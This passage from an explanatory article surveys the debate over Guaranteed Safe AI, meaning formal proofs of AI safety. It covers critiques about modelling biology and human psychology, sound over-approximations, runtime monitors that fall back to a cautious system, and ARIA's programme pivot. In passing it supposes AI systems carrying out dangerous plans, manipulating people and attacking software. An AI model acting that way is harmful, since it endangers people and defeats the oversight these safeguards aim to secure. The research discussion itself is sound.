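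Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving a piece of DNA harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. A simulation of the body would also have to start from its detailed state, which nobody knows how to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem in a footnote, noting that even with a perfect model of physics, one couldn't tell whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

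*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the 2024 paper's co-authors, answers that a model can be reliable without being exact. If all that matters is that a machine stays below 50 degrees, the model can predict a range that is certain to include the temperature instead of the exact value. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation. The theorem about a range of false-match rates works the same way. Martinez Suñe similarly objects to Dickson's suggestion that the approach depends on guaranteeing a failure rate of zero.

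But a range wide enough to be certain may be too wide to be useful. A model in which any pedestrian might step into the road at any moment is realistic, but it can't be used to prove that a car can safely drive past one at normal speed. Narrowing the model to what pedestrians usually do makes the proof possible, but the proof then relies on an assumption that will sometimes be false. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, which a guarantee against manipulation would seem to need. Another dismissed the idea that useful over-approximations are feasible.

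The reply also recommends a runtime monitor, a program that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious backup system when they diverge. The second commenter liked the idea but thought that anyone who really had a guarantee wouldn't need a monitor. That would be true if the guarantee were unconditional, but this one depends on the model. A monitor is a sensible way to notice that the model has stopped fitting, although it can't help if the first sign of trouble is the catastrophe itself.

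Dalrymple and colleagues respond more generally that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They add that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need accurate models of the world, so such models must be possible. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker can try several plans and needs only one to work, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do.

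Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replied to Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that physicists already know the laws governing everyday life, and that engineers should design systems whose safety can be proved instead of trying to prove things about existing systems. Other commenters doubted that anyone could derive even something as ordinary as the freezing of water from the laws of particle physics without further observations. One, who supports verified software, described a program whose harmless-looking requests trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule this out, the specification would have to include every way the rest of the internet could go wrong. Omohundro then described the narrower aim of making software, hardware and cryptography secure against attacks by AI systems.

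The critics mostly accept that narrower aim. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the proposals for biology to a request for a thousand years of progress. He still supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't regard it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

### Work since 2024

The British research agency ARIA set up a £59 million programme, initially led by Dalrymple, to develop these ideas. One of its original goals was to show that AI could control physical systems, such as energy grids, with mathematical guarantees. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has since dropped a planned second round of funding for such projects and turned to cybersecurity.

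ARIA said it changed the programme because AI had advanced faster than expected, not because physical systems had proved too hard to model, so the change doesn't settle the argument in Dickson's favour. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme needed to have an effect sooner and that results come faster in information technology. But the programme will now do less to test the most disputed claim.

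The evidence is better for verified software inside physical machines. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan for the programme from May 2026, cites an earlier American project in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. Those proofs protected the helicopter's software from intruders but did not show that the helicopter would fly safely.

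One team in the first round of physical projects, which is continuing, is studying how AI could manage the supply of medicines. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of what they do. No prover could have replaced the interviews, because no written set of premises contained the facts the models needed.

Ammann says the guarantees for such planning tools hold "relative to a formal model". For models of the climate, epidemics or the economy, where the causes are uncertain, she suggests it may be necessary to verify consistency instead of correctness. A consistency check could catch an epidemic model whose age groups add up to more than the whole population, or one with two different infection rates for the same disease. If the model uses the same wrong rate throughout, only a comparison with actual case counts will reveal the error.
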